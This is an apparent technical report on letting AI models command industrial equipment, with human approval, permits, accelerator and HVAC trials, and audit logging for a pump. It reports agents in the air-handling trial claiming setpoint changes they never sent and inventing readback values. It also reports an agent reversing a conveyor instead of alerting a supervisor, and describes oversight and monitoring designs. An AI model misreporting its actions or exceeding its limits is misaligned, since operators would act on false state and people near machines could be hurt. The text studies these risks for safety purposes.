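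Anthropic then ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

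At a catch rate of 13.6%, approval prevents fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Anthropic published this result while announcing that a classifier would replace most approval prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had little to lose. An operator who starts three motors a week and knows the people who repair them may do far better. This is a reason to measure operators' catch rate before relying on it. The same method, replacing the text of a harmless request with a dangerous one, would work on a training simulator.

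### Fewer requests and better reviewers

The obvious response to this evidence is to ask people for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first applies the refusal rules, then the rules that allow low-risk actions, and sends only the remaining actions to a person. The rules depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

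At P-101, software would refuse a setpoint above 5.0 bar or a start under an open permit. It would run `read_trend` without asking for approval. A person would decide on other starts and on setpoints within the permitted range. If three of a day's 200 calls need that decision, the operator can spend ten minutes on each, or half an hour in total.

Automatic refusal works best where no legitimate task needs the action. In the study of user-written policies, a "never" rule for private data would have blocked all the overreach in that category and none of the required actions. Three other categories contained both required and unwanted actions, so no single rule would have worked for them. Starting a pump can also be either required or unwanted, so it needs a decision each time.

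Tool design can also reduce the number of approval requests. Du and colleagues advise developers to offer one tool for a whole operation, such as taking an image at a given position, instead of separate tools for motors, shutters and detectors. A person can judge "run the 70-minute test at 4.4 bar" more easily than a dozen separate writes to the controller.

Another response is to add a second reviewer. Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania, quoted in the Finnish electronics publication ETN, says a second expert often checks changes to industrial networks before anyone makes them. He wants changes proposed by AI to get the same check and to have a rollback plan prepared in advance.

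If each reviewer independently catches a fraction c of bad requests, two reviewers together catch 1 − (1 − c)² of them. Two reviewers who each catch 80% would together catch 96%, while two who each catch 13.6% would catch only 25%. Real reviewers aren't independent, since the second may check less carefully after seeing the first one's signature.

Anthropic's experiment hints that different reviewers can miss the same commands. Its classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. That is about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall, so commands that got past the software were more likely to get past people too. Six is a small number, but the result suggests choosing a second reviewer with different information. At P-101, a technician standing beside the pump would add more than another operator looking at the same screen.

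Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though a classifier with an 89% block rate might seem a better approver than a person. A classifier trained on coding sessions also cannot detect whether a technician has left the pump house.

### Permits and change procedures

Many plants already collect this kind of information through a permit-to-work system, in which an authorised person issues a written permit for a hazardous job, stating the equipment, the work, the isolations and the hours. The people doing the job accept the permit and hand it back when they have finished and cleared the area. Until then, nobody may return the equipment to service.

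Human approval of the assistant's actions should depend on the permit process and never replace it. The tool server can read the permit's status before it sends an approval request and again before it runs the call. The assistant must have no way to close a permit, because if it could also call `start_pump`, it could remove one of the conditions on its own start. The permit office also covers jobs the assistant has no record of, such as painting from a ladder beside P-101.

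The assistant's recommendations for changing settings can go through the same procedures as any other proposed change. A proposal for 4.8 bar would then reach the engineer tracking the rising vibration, who would not see a pop-up on the operator's screen.

Where AI actively updates control logic, the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies recommends requiring a person to step in at points triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change of state. It also recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. Approval assumes that the approver understands the situation, and this training helps because someone who can read the gauge or listen to the bearing doesn't depend on the assistant's description of the pump. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills these checks require.

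### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system in a safe state.

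The article doesn't require human approval before every action. It explicitly requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification and with some exceptions. For an industrial assistant, oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider decides whether `start_pump` needs approval, and could reasonably conclude that it does.

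Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, because such rules add friction without necessarily improving safety. It found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic treats oversight as the ability to intervene when it matters. It acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test and review before release.

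Intervention is enough only if the person can act before the harm occurs. P-101's setpoint can move by at most 0.2 bar an hour, so an operator who watches the trend has time to reverse a poor change. The plant might let the assistant make small changes without approval, as long as it counts them in the assistant's action authority and stops calling the assistant advisory. But a motor can reach full speed in a second or two, and pressing a stop button after that is too late to protect someone whose hand is on the coupling.

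## Assistants that do command equipment: deployments and trials

Language models have commanded few machines that respond as fast as a pump motor. In the published cases, mostly from particle accelerators and university laboratories, the equipment usually responds slowly or runs where nobody can touch it. These cases show that a model can operate real equipment through restricted tools, but they provide little evidence of how often it would go wrong.

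### Measurements on particle accelerators

The Advanced Light Source in California is a synchrotron, a ring of circulating electrons that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. Its control room has an assistant built on Osprey, the platform that can pause for approval before any side effect. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) presents the assistant as the first of its kind to run a multi-stage physics experiment on a working light source.

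The experiment concerned insertion devices, which are rows of magnets on either side of the electron beam. The gap between the rows affects both the X-rays and the beam itself. A user asked the assistant to move each device through its recent range of gaps and back, measuring the height of the beam at 30 points. The assistant worked in five steps:

1. It converted "the last three days" into dates.
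2. It searched a database of about 10,000 control channels for the ones it needed.
3. It wrote a program that found each device's largest and smallest gap in the stored readings.
4. It wrote a second program that moved the devices and measured the beam.
5. It wrote a third program to plot the results.

Software analysed the generated code before it ran, and the site's settings required an operator to approve all write access. The range came from stored readings, so the devices moved only to gaps within the range they had used in the past three days. As the physicists expected, the plots showed no significant difference between opening and closing the gap.

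One approval of such a program covers many commands. With 30 points in each direction, the program sends about 60 gap settings to each device. Each point takes five seconds of waiting and one second of measuring, so each device takes at least six minutes. An operator who approves the program needs to check the range and the loop, since nobody will review the individual movements.

Hellert and colleagues report that preparation time fell from several hours to a few minutes, which they call a gain of two orders of magnitude. In their separate paper on Osprey, they put the manual work at a couple of hours, so the gain may be closer to 30 or 40 times. The measurement still took about an hour. Both papers appear to describe the same sweep, and a single success can't give a failure rate. If a failure caused a beam loss, the facility would stop for at least half an hour, which across 40 stations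 is a loss of at least 20 station-hours.

The Advanced Photon Source in Illinois also uses Osprey on its accelerator, mostly to read data. Du and colleagues describe an agent that searched two years of records to count how often each beam position monitor had dropped out, so that staff could choose which to repair first. Another agent looked for the cause of a 60-hertz wobble in the beam. The necessary measurements didn't exist yet, so the agent configured and triggered a recording, the only command either task required. It found a pattern across one family of magnets and a single power supply that stood out from the rest, which staff have scheduled for inspection.

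The agent can move or adjust the accelerator only through well-defined measurement procedures. One procedure measures emittance (which describes how tightly the electrons are packed) in the injector that feeds the ring. The agent selects a configuration, starts an existing routine that scans a magnet, and returns the fitted results. Unlike the agent in California, it doesn't write the scanning program itself. Using an existing routine follows Du and colleagues' advice to use fixed routines for repeated procedures.

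They are cautious because the accelerator has a few million channels in one control system, and every experimental station depends on it. Osprey also doesn't yet resolve conflicts between agents that try to use the same subsystem. Individual stations are easier to separate. At the facility's X-ray nanoprobe, a user asked for a fine scan around the centre of a boundary in a sample. The agent found the boundary in overview images, fitted a line to it, calculated the centre and made one scan call. A wrong position there would mainly waste that user group's measuring time.

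Smaller laboratories have adopted similar designs. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), an agent submits experiments to a machine that traps charged atoms, and a separate authorisation layer checks every call. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that writes recipes for coating mirrors. All the limits on this agent are in the existing control software, and nobody has tested them against deliberate attempts to break them. They protect only the machine, so a permitted recipe can still produce a bad mirror.

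### Holding a process at a target

Adjusting P-101's discharge pressure is more like running an air-conditioning plant than running an accelerator experiment. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let agents change setpoints on a plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The plant consists of commercial equipment controlled by an ordinary PLC, and several research groups use it daily.

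In eight runs, the agents had to raise the dew point (a measure of moisture) of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C. They could change only the humidity setpoint, between 3% and 7%. In the other six runs, they had to warm the chamber about 0.6 °C by adjusting the supply-air temperature between 15 and 21 °C.

The same software checked every command. It first checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in range, and whether a person had recently changed anything. It then checked the size of the step, the total change so far and the time since the last change. If the command passed, the software wrote the value and read it back.

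The agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs succeeded within about an hour. The two failed runs began with an unusually warm chamber, so the target may have been out of reach. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be between 57% and 98%.

The checking software refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the run didn't allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Joo and Kim deliberately didn't tell the agents which setpoint they could use, so the number of refusals overstates how reckless the agents were. Eleven of the 15 commands for a disallowed setpoint were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting along with the supply air. Even so, the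 agents learned their limits by having commands refused, which is safe only if the software enforces those limits reliably.

More worryingly, in at least four runs the agents reported setpoint changes that hadn't happened because they had never sent the commands. One agent sent no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and for four of them it invented values that it claimed to have read back from the plant. It twice saw that the setpoint was unchanged and blamed the plant.

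Permission limits can't catch this error, because there is no command to refuse. At P-101, an operator who believed the pressure had risen to 4.8 bar might open another cooling circuit while the pump was still at 4.6. The choice of model made a large difference. With GLM-5.2, which ran both tasks, 24% to 68% of the factual claims in a run lacked support in the evidence available at that point. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's values at every turn, the share was 4% to 19%.

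Success at these tasks doesn't by itself justify using a language model. In one run, the agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%, then lowered it to 5.5% after the dew point rose. A conventional control loop could probably do the same.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, made that comparison on two small laboratory heaters, one with a fan blowing on it. A model had to keep their average temperature steady by choosing a power between 0 and 0.3 watts for each. Other agents checked whether each proposal would bring the temperature closer to the target and stay within the power range, and sent back those that failed for revision. The model was compared with a PID controller, a standard formula that calculates its output from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

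GPT-3.5's average error was about 35% larger than the PID controller's on the physical heaters and nearly three times as large in simulation, although the abstract describes their performance as similar. The simulation paused while the model worked, which made the task easier. On the real equipment, the heaters kept changing temperature during each decision, which took 34 seconds on average and up to 73.

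Some of the model's mistakes were in basic physics. It gave both heaters equal power when one was already hotter, and in one calculation it ignored heat loss. Its temperature predictions drifted to 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. The checking agents caught some bad proposals, but when the system ran out of revisions, it applied the best action it had found instead of failing closed.

These were old models, and a current one would make fewer such errors, but it would still have to outperform a formula that runs in milliseconds and costs almost nothing. Vyas and Mercangöz accept that PID control remains the best choice where response time matters, and they see more promise in using language models to supervise or advise.

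### Choosing a command when something goes wrong

Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a dissertation at the University of Stuttgart, tried using language models to handle situations that nobody programmed, which fixed formulas can't do. The agents work through a digital twin, a software representation of equipment that stays synchronised with the real thing. The twin describes the state of the machines to the agents and offers the machines' functions as services that the agents can call.

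On a modular production system in the university's laboratory, agents planned 50 tasks that people had described in ordinary language. The system successfully carried out 88% of the plans. In a second test of 100 cases, the agents received a series of events and had to produce the next command, which counted as correct if it matched a reference answer. Judging by the percentages, 68 cases were routine and 32 were exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors.

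| Model | Routine cases correct | Exceptions correct | All cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 41% | 81% |
| GPT-4o after extra training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87% | 50% | 75% |
| Llama-3-70B after extra training | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Mistral-7Bx8 | 34% | 19% | 29% |
| Mistral-7Bx8 after extra training | 61% | 9% | 45% |

Without extra training, GPT-4o made no mistakes on the work that ordinary controllers already do well, but it got most of the exceptions wrong. In one test case, a conveyor failed to move forward. The reference answer was to alert a supervisor. The agent instead commanded the conveyor to reverse to clear a possible jam, which is a reasonable response to a jam but dangerous if somebody is reaching into the conveyor.

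The extra training used pairs of events and commands from the system's own operation. Xia reports 95% to 100% accuracy for the trained models, but this range omits the Mistral model, which scored 45%. Even though GPT-4o handled all 32 test exceptions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 9%. Training also helps most with exceptions like those in the examples, whereas the main reason to use a language model is to handle exceptions nobody has collected. Xia says the gains depend on representative training data.

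The experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so newer models might handle the exceptions without extra training. But matching a reference answer doesn't prove that a command is safe on real equipment, and a different but equally safe command would count as an error.

Vyas and Mercangöz also tested recovery from faults, using diagrams with 4 to 25 operating states and arrows for the permitted changes between them. GPT-4o and its smaller version always found a permitted route from the faulty state to the normal one within five revisions. An ordinary search program would find a route on the first attempt whenever one existed. The models were also told which state the equipment was in, which in a plant is harder to work out than the route.

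### What vendors have announced

On 21 October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced that they would develop AI agents for industrial operations. According to Chemical Processing, a trade publication, the agents are meant to identify emerging problems, assess their effects and "recommend or initiate corrective actions". The first planned applications are control-system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy optimisation.

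This is a company statement about a planned product, and the report gives no trial results. "Initiate" could mean restarting a monitoring program, opening a work order or changing the speed of a pump. A buyer would need the list of permitted actions to tell which. The companies also say that staff will stay in control of critical decisions, but not who decides what is critical.

The announcement builds on a deployment at CMPC Chile, a maker of pulp, paper and packaging, which has used Schneider Electric's system for three years to monitor the health and availability of its control systems. No agents act in that deployment. Experience with monitoring is useful for finding faults, but it can't show how often an agent would choose the wrong correction.

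### The case for command authority

Supporters of letting assistants command equipment point to speed, routine work and a shortage of staff. Vyas and Mercangöz cite a forecast that 2.1 million American manufacturing jobs could go unfilled by 2030. They add that operators get little practice with rare faults and must handle them under time pressure and a flood of alarms.

The speed argument is strongest for preparation. At the Advanced Light Source, the assistant saved hours of searching for channels and writing programs. It would still save most of that time if it had no write access and an operator ran the finished program. A language model may be slower than the controller it replaces at carrying out the action itself, as happened with the heaters.

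Much routine work doesn't need a language model either, because ordinary automation can repeat a known sequence more cheaply and reliably. Language models are better suited to jobs that differ each time and come up too rarely for anyone to write a dedicated program. The gap sweep was one such job. In a factory, an equivalent might be testing 40 pumps of different makes after a change to the cooling system. An assistant that could adapt the test to each pump and run it would save more than one that only wrote instructions.

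Staff shortages make it more attractive to let an assistant command equipment, but harder to supervise one that does. The accelerators have physicists and control engineers who can judge a proposed program, but a plant that wants an assistant because its last control engineer has retired may have nobody who can set the limits or recognise a bad command. Rare faults raise a similar problem, since Xia's untrained models performed worst in the cases where an inexperienced operator would most want help.

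### The case against

A small chance of a severe error can outweigh many small savings. Suppose each command saves an amount *b*, a harmful command gets through with probability *p*, and the resulting loss is *L*. Financially, the authority is worthwhile only if

*b* > *pL*

If a command saves €10 of labour and a loss of cooling water costs €50,000, the probability *p* that a command is harmful must be below 1 in 5,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent commands without a harmful one. Joo and Kim's 14 runs included only 36 accepted commands. This calculation leaves out injuries, which a plant can't justify by saving labour.

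Evidence from industry is also limited, since few of the systems in Henkel and colleagues' review had evidence from conditions close to operational use. Published demonstrations probably also overstate success, because laboratories have little reason to write papers about agents that failed to run their experiments.

Responsibility is harder to settle than accuracy. Suppose an operator asks the assistant to reduce P-101's vibration, and the assistant lowers the pressure to 4.2 bar. The value is within the range an engineer approved, but a machine downstream overheats. The operator didn't choose 4.2 bar, the engineer didn't choose when to apply it, and the vendor may have replaced the model the week before. Xia leaves the division of responsibility between operators, engineers and agents to future research. A plant can't wait for that research, so it should grant the assistant each command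 only after someone who understands the process has agreed to be named as responsible for it.

For most factories, the case against letting assistants command equipment is currently stronger than the case for it. The case against is weakest for small, reversible adjustments, where a plant can easily collect its own evidence and a mistake does little harm.

### From research facilities to an ordinary factory

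The cases with real equipment differ in how much the agent could do and in who was watching.

| Case | What the agent could command | Limits and checks | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, California | Movement of magnet gaps | Code analysis and restricted write access | An operator approved all write access |
| Injector, Illinois | An existing magnet scan | Permitted channels and a limit for each | Staff chose which procedures to allow |
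| Air-handling plant | One setpoint per run | Fixed checks on every command | Researchers set the task, and nobody approved single commands |
| Two heaters | Up to 0.3 watts each | Other agents, one with a range-checking tool | Researchers ran the experiment |
| Production system, Stuttgart | Functions offered by the digital twin | Only defined services were available | Staff monitored the experiments continuously |

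In all of these deployments and trials, the agent had a narrow task, and people who knew the equipment had decided beforehand what the agent could access. In the three strongest cases, the accelerators and the air-handling plant, ordinary software also restricted the agent's commands. A factory can copy these conditions. The checks on the air-handling plant would work for P-101 with almost no changes, because both involve a slow adjustment within a known range.

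Machine protection is harder to copy in a factory. Large accelerators have independent systems that shut off the beam when something goes wrong, and they keep people out of the shielded areas while it is running, so a bad command may waste beam time or damage a component but is unlikely to catch someone's hand. Factory staff work next to the machines, and at P-101's coupling only the lockout protects them.

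The research facilities also have the advantage of good documentation. The assistant in California searched a database of channels organised in a form that most synchrotrons already use. Xia's method also needs accurate digital descriptions of separate modules, and he expects it to work less well on older systems whose parts are tightly connected. In a factory where three pumps have nearly identical tags and one drawing is out of date, an agent could send a reasonable setpoint to the wrong pump.

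The air-handling trial is therefore the best guide for an ordinary factory, and it supports giving an assistant only modest authority. It involved slow changes to one setpoint at a time, and the researchers restored the original value after every run. None of these trials gives evidence about starting a motor from standstill with maintenance staff nearby, so they don't support giving P-101's assistant `start_pump`.

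Du and colleagues recommend introducing agents in stages, first giving them read-only access, then letting them propose changes, and only later letting them execute selected procedures. At P-101, the first command could trigger a detailed vibration recording, like the one that helped trace the 60-hertz wobble. The recording would give the engineers better evidence about the bearing without changing the pump's speed or pressure.

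## Logging and oversight: showing that the assistant stayed within its boundary

In the South Korean air-handling trial, one agent reported five setpoint changes although it had sent no commands. The plant therefore needs records from outside the model before it gives P-101's assistant access to any command.

### What an investigator needs to know

After an incident at P-101, an investigator will have five questions:

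1. What did the assistant read?
2. What did it propose?
3. Who approved the proposal?
4. Which command ran?
5. What did the pump then do?

What the assistant proposes, what the operator approves and what the equipment does may all differ. The assistant may propose a setpoint of 4.4 bar and the operator may approve 4.5. The network may then lose the command, or the controller may accept it while a faulty drive keeps the pump at its old speed. A single log line reading "setpoint changed to 4.5 bar" would not show any of this.

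Du and colleagues recommend separate records for the diagnosis, the proposed change, the authorised execution and the verified recovery. Recovery counts as verified only when new measurements meet an explicit criterion, such as P-101's vibration staying below 4.0 millimetres per second for a week, not when the command completes.

The assistant's closing message can't establish who approved a command, whether it ran or what the pump did. Du and colleagues don't accept such a message in place of an execution record. The message still belongs in the log, because it may explain what the operator did after reading it.

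For the first question, the log needs the settings of each analysis as well as its result. Di Maggio (2026), in *Predictive Maintenance MCP*, describes a tool server for vibration analysis that saves the inputs, parameters and results of every call in files separate from the conversation. One of its tools looks for bearing damage. A defect in a bearing's outer ring causes vibration at the frequency

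f = (n/2) × fᵣ × (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

where n is the number of balls or rollers, fᵣ the shaft's revolutions per second, d the diameter of a ball, D the diameter of the circle the balls run on, and φ their contact angle. With nine balls, 25 revolutions per second, d/D = 0.2 and φ = 0, the defect appears at 90 hertz. If the assistant enters eight balls by mistake, the tool looks at 80 hertz and may find nothing. "No bearing damage found" reads the same in both cases, but the saved parameter exposes the error. The server is a proof of concept, and Di Maggio evaluated its workflow without measuring how often it diagnoses faults correctly.

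An empty result also needs an explanation. Du and colleagues distinguish a completed check that found nothing from one that couldn't run because an instrument was unavailable, access was restricted or data collection failed. For example, a report of "no alarms this week" is unreliable if the alarm log has been down since Tuesday.

### One setpoint change, field by field

In this invented record, an operator asks the assistant on Wednesday 7 October to reduce the load on P-101's worn bearing. The record traces the request from the control room to the pipe.

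| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 0413 | Harness, which passes it to every later component |
| Assistant's identity | `assistant-p101` | Tool server's login |
| User | Operator 27, control-room screen 2 | Site login system |
| Software | Model build of 14 September, instructions version 17, tool list version 9 | Harness |
| User's request | 10:01:12, "Vibration on P-101 is still climbing. Can we ease the pressure slightly?" | Harness |
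| Sources retrieved | Vibration from 16 September to 7 October, last value 4.4 mm/s at 09:58; manual revision 6, page 41 | Tool server |
| Proposal | Lower the setpoint from 4.6 to 4.5 bar | Harness |
| Tool and arguments | `write_setpoint`, P-101, 4.5 bar | Harness |
| Policy decision | Allowed under rule set 12: operator logged in, value in range, step 0.1 bar, no change in the past hour, no active alarm | Tool server |
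| Approval | Operator 27 at 10:02:37, for this call only, valid until 10:12 | Harness |
| Command sent | 10:02:41, write of 4.5 bar forwarded | Gateway |
| Controller response | 10:02:41, accepted; setpoint reads back as 4.5 bar | Controller, through the gateway |
| Assistant's account | 10:02:44, "P-101 is now running at 4.5 bar" | Model |
| Later measurements | Pressure 4.6 bar at 10:02:45 and 4.5 bar at 10:03:20; vibration 4.3 mm/s at 11:00 | Historian |

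The assistant reported 4.5 bar while the pipe was still at 4.6, about half a minute before the pressure reached 4.5. The early report did no harm here, but after a command to stop a machine, a similarly early report could lead someone to reach for a shaft that was still turning.

The software field must record the model that ran, which may differ from the one in the settings file. Otherwise, an investigator might test the wrong model and never reproduce the error. Du and colleagues describe harnesses that switch to a second model when the first is unreachable, and they advise showing the user the switch or asking for approval.

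The log should keep the source passages themselves or an exact copy of each revision, since a page may be corrected later. Du and colleagues also separate the time an event happened from the time it entered the records. If a technician hands back a permit at 13:42 and the office enters it at 14:10, a check at 14:00 would still show the permit as open. Du and colleagues would also record the state of the control lock and any operator override.

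### Clocks

The timestamps for the approval (10:02:37) and the command (10:02:41) come from different computers. If the gateway's clock ran ten seconds slow, the log would show the command at 10:02:31, six seconds before the approval.

If every clock is within *e* seconds of the true time, two clocks can disagree by up to 2*e*, so timestamps show the order of two events only if they are more than 2*e* apart. The timestamps here are four seconds apart, so *e* has to be below two seconds. Computers on one site can easily manage that by correcting their clocks against a shared time server. An old controller may not be able to do this, in which case the gateway should timestamp the controller's reply on arrival. The command can also include its approval number, which links the two records even when the clocks are wrong.

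CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the draft of an international standard on AI logging, requires technical documentation to justify the accuracy and precision of any timestamps. It also calls for some way to determine the time zone. When European clocks go back on 25 October, the hour from 02:00 to 03:00 happens twice, so an entry for 02:30 without a time zone could refer to either of two moments.

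### Protecting the record and comparing copies

Someone who made or approved a bad change might want to alter the log, so the assistant's account should be able to add entries but never change or delete them. The log should also be on a server that the harness's administrators don't control.

Software can make alterations detectable with a hash function, which calculates a short fingerprint from any data. A change of one digit produces a completely different fingerprint. If rᵢ is entry number i and H is the hash function, the log stores

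hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where ‖ means that the software joins the previous fingerprint to the new entry. Changing 4.5 to 4.7 in one entry would alter its fingerprint and all the later ones. A person with control of the whole log could recalculate them, so the plant should copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system every hour. Anyone who then rewrote an entry from before the last copy would produce a mismatch. The chain can't correct an entry that was false from the start. If the harness records the wrong user, the chain preserves the wrong name.

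The harness has the conversation and the approval, while the gateway has the commands that actually entered the control network. With both logs and the controller's own record, software can look for gaps:

| Mismatch | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Call in the harness log, nothing at the gateway | The tool server refused the call, or the network lost it |
| Command at the gateway, nothing in the harness log | A script or another program used the assistant's route |
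| Change at the controller, nothing at the gateway | An operator used an ordinary screen, or a program went around the gateway |

The third mismatch will occur often because operators change settings too. The software has to use the operators' log to exclude those changes before it alerts anyone.

If the logging system failed silently, all these comparisons would appear to show no problems. Du and colleagues warn against reporting an agent as healthy when it is still running but has lost its source of observations. To detect such a failure, the plant could send a forbidden request to a dummy channel each morning and check that the log records the refusal.

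If the log server fails, the tool server should reject the assistant's commands until the log server is running again. The EU's Machinery Regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex) has a similar rule for autonomous mobile machines with a remote supervisory function, which must be unable to operate while that function is inactive. P-101 isn't mobile, but the principle suits its assistant.

### Alerts and permission reviews

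The engineers should get an immediate alert for any command without a matching approval and for any refused command. A refused `write_setpoint` may come from a typing error, a table that the model misread, or text that somebody planted in a document. If the assistant's instructions include its limits, refusals should be rare enough for a person to investigate each one.

Calls that are permitted but unusual are harder to monitor. CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to compare a system's false positives with how often real problems occur. Suppose a site's assistants make 6,000 calls a month and three of them are harmful. A detector that flags 90% of harmful calls and 2% of harmless ones would produce about 123 alerts a month, and fewer than three of those would be real. Staff who find nothing in the first hundred alerts will probably stop checking them.

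If the same detector examined only the 60 commands issued each month, including the three harmful ones, it would raise about four alerts, and most of them would be correct.

Engineers should also regularly compare the permissions they have granted with those the assistant has used since the last review. Unused permissions are candidates for removal. Some may be left over from a trial, but people may still need others occasionally. If operators change P-101's setpoint through the assistant three times a year on average, at random times, the chance that a 90-day log shows no change is e^(−3 × 90/365), or about 48%. Over a full year, the chance falls to about 5%. The engineers should review a year of use where they can, and ask the pump's operators before removing anything.

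### Reviewing every change

A software update may make a previously safe setpoint change unsafe, so any change to the assistant or its connections should trigger a review before it goes live.

| What changes | Example of what can go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | A new version of `submit_work_order` accepts priority 1 | List every accepted call again |
| The model | The same question now leads to a setpoint request | Repeat old requests against simulated equipment |
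| The instructions | Without one deleted sentence, the model retries refused values | Repeat old requests, including ones the software refused |
| A connected workflow | Other software starts to act on the assistant's output | Trace the reactions again |

The log is a good source of test cases. Engineers can give a new model last month's 200 most varied requests and compare its tool calls with the old model's. They need a simulator for this, because the recorded results no longer apply once the new model makes a different call. These tests cover only situations that have already come up.

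CISA and its partners recommend testing first on infrastructure built for that purpose, then on more realistic equipment outside production. At P-101, that equipment could be a spare controller connected to a simulated pump. The assistant should reach the real pump only after passing both stages.

Du and colleagues want tools and skills (stored instructions for particular tasks) released in reviewed, numbered versions, with a way to return to the previous one. Lessons the assistant has learned in service should be handled the same way. An agent may propose a new procedure after a successful repair, but an expert should evaluate it before it changes how the assistant works. If a vendor hosts the model, the plant may be unable to return to an old version once the vendor withdraws it, so the two should agree on a period when the old and new versions are both available.

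### How a script can give an advisory assistant a command

Suppose that in January the read-only assistant starts producing a daily status for P-101. The harness posts it, as "normal" or "needs attention", on a web page for the maintenance planners. A planner who reads "needs attention" decides what to do, so the assistant is advisory.

In March, the production team wants fewer surprise breakdowns, so somebody writes a ten-line script that checks the page at six every morning. If the status is "needs attention", the script moves the flow to P-102 and stops P-101.

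The assistant has the same model, instructions, tools and credentials as in January, and its own log looks no different. But the status now stops P-101 without anyone deciding to, so stopping P-101 has become part of the assistant's action authority. If the assistant misreads a trend while P-102 is out for repair, the plant loses its cooling water.

A review of the assistant alone would miss this change because it happened elsewhere. CISA and its partners tell operators to keep an inventory of AI components and the other components that rely on them. To keep that inventory accurate, the plant could require a login for the status page and give programs accounts only after a safety review. The script's author might still have it use a personal login to avoid the paperwork. Visits at exactly 06:00:00 every day, including weekends, would reveal that a script was using the login.

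The production team's idea may have been good, but nobody had assessed it. The engineers can then either put a planner's decision back between the status and the stop, or approve the automatic stop and treat the assistant as one that commands equipment, with the tests and limits this requires.

### Switching the assistant off

Anyone on shift should be able to switch off the assistant without going through the model. At P-101, a switch in the control room could start this sequence:

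1. The gateway removes the assistant's write access.
2. The tool server cancels waiting calls and unused approvals.
3. The login system disables `assistant-p101`, which also ends its access to data.
4. An operator checks whether the equipment is still carrying out an earlier command.

Du and colleagues warn that a request to cancel an operation doesn't show that the operation has stopped. If P-101's controller is halfway through a 70-minute test at 4.4 bar, disabling the assistant won't end the test, so the last step is for the operator to decide whether to let it finish.

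A switch that disables only commands is useful because a technician may still need the assistant to search the manuals when write access is off. CISA and its partners advise plants buying equipment with built-in AI features to specify in the contract when those features can be disabled, and to give the operator that control. They also recommend setting performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to systems without AI. P-101's engineers might withdraw write access after one unapproved command, or after two false reports of completed work in a month.

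The plant also has to work without the assistant. At the Advanced Photon Source, developers are building B-PILOT, a program for planning and monitoring experiments that has an optional chat assistant. According to Du and colleagues, the program runs fully even when no language model is available. P-101's technicians likewise need a way to open the isolation procedure, view the vibration trend and file a work order without the assistant. They should practise this, perhaps on one shift every three months, since a backup that nobody has used for two years may no longer work.

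Switching off the assistant can have side effects too. Since the March change, the script at P-101 has depended on the daily status from the assistant. If the script treats a missing status as "normal", it will give a false all-clear every morning while the assistant is off. The script should treat a missing status as unknown and tell a planner.

### Legal duties and standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by providers and deployers (the organisations that use the system). A substantial modification is an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For a high-risk assistant, a workflow like the March script could well count as a substantial modification.

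The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. It does not specifically require the provider of an industrial assistant to log tool arguments or controller responses, so the provider has to work out which events to log.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Record keeping*, a guide to these duties, gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26. It adds that a deployer must report a serious incident first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

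The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 (tekom Europe, *New Machinery Regulation*, 2023), also requires records. As adopted in 2023, it requires control systems to keep a tracing log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after the machine enters service. Under a separate requirement, safety systems with self-evolving behaviour must record data on their safety-related decisions. Both records are meant to show authorities that the machine conforms to the rules. A language model that doesn't learn in service and has no part in a safety function would probably fall outside the second requirement.

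IEC 62443-3-3, the part of the industrial security series that covers whole systems, requires control systems to be able to record security-related events, including access control, request errors, configuration changes, and backup and restore operations. Each record must include a time, source, category, type, identifier and result. A log that meets this requirement could therefore contain P-101's new setpoint without the conversation or the manual page that led to it.

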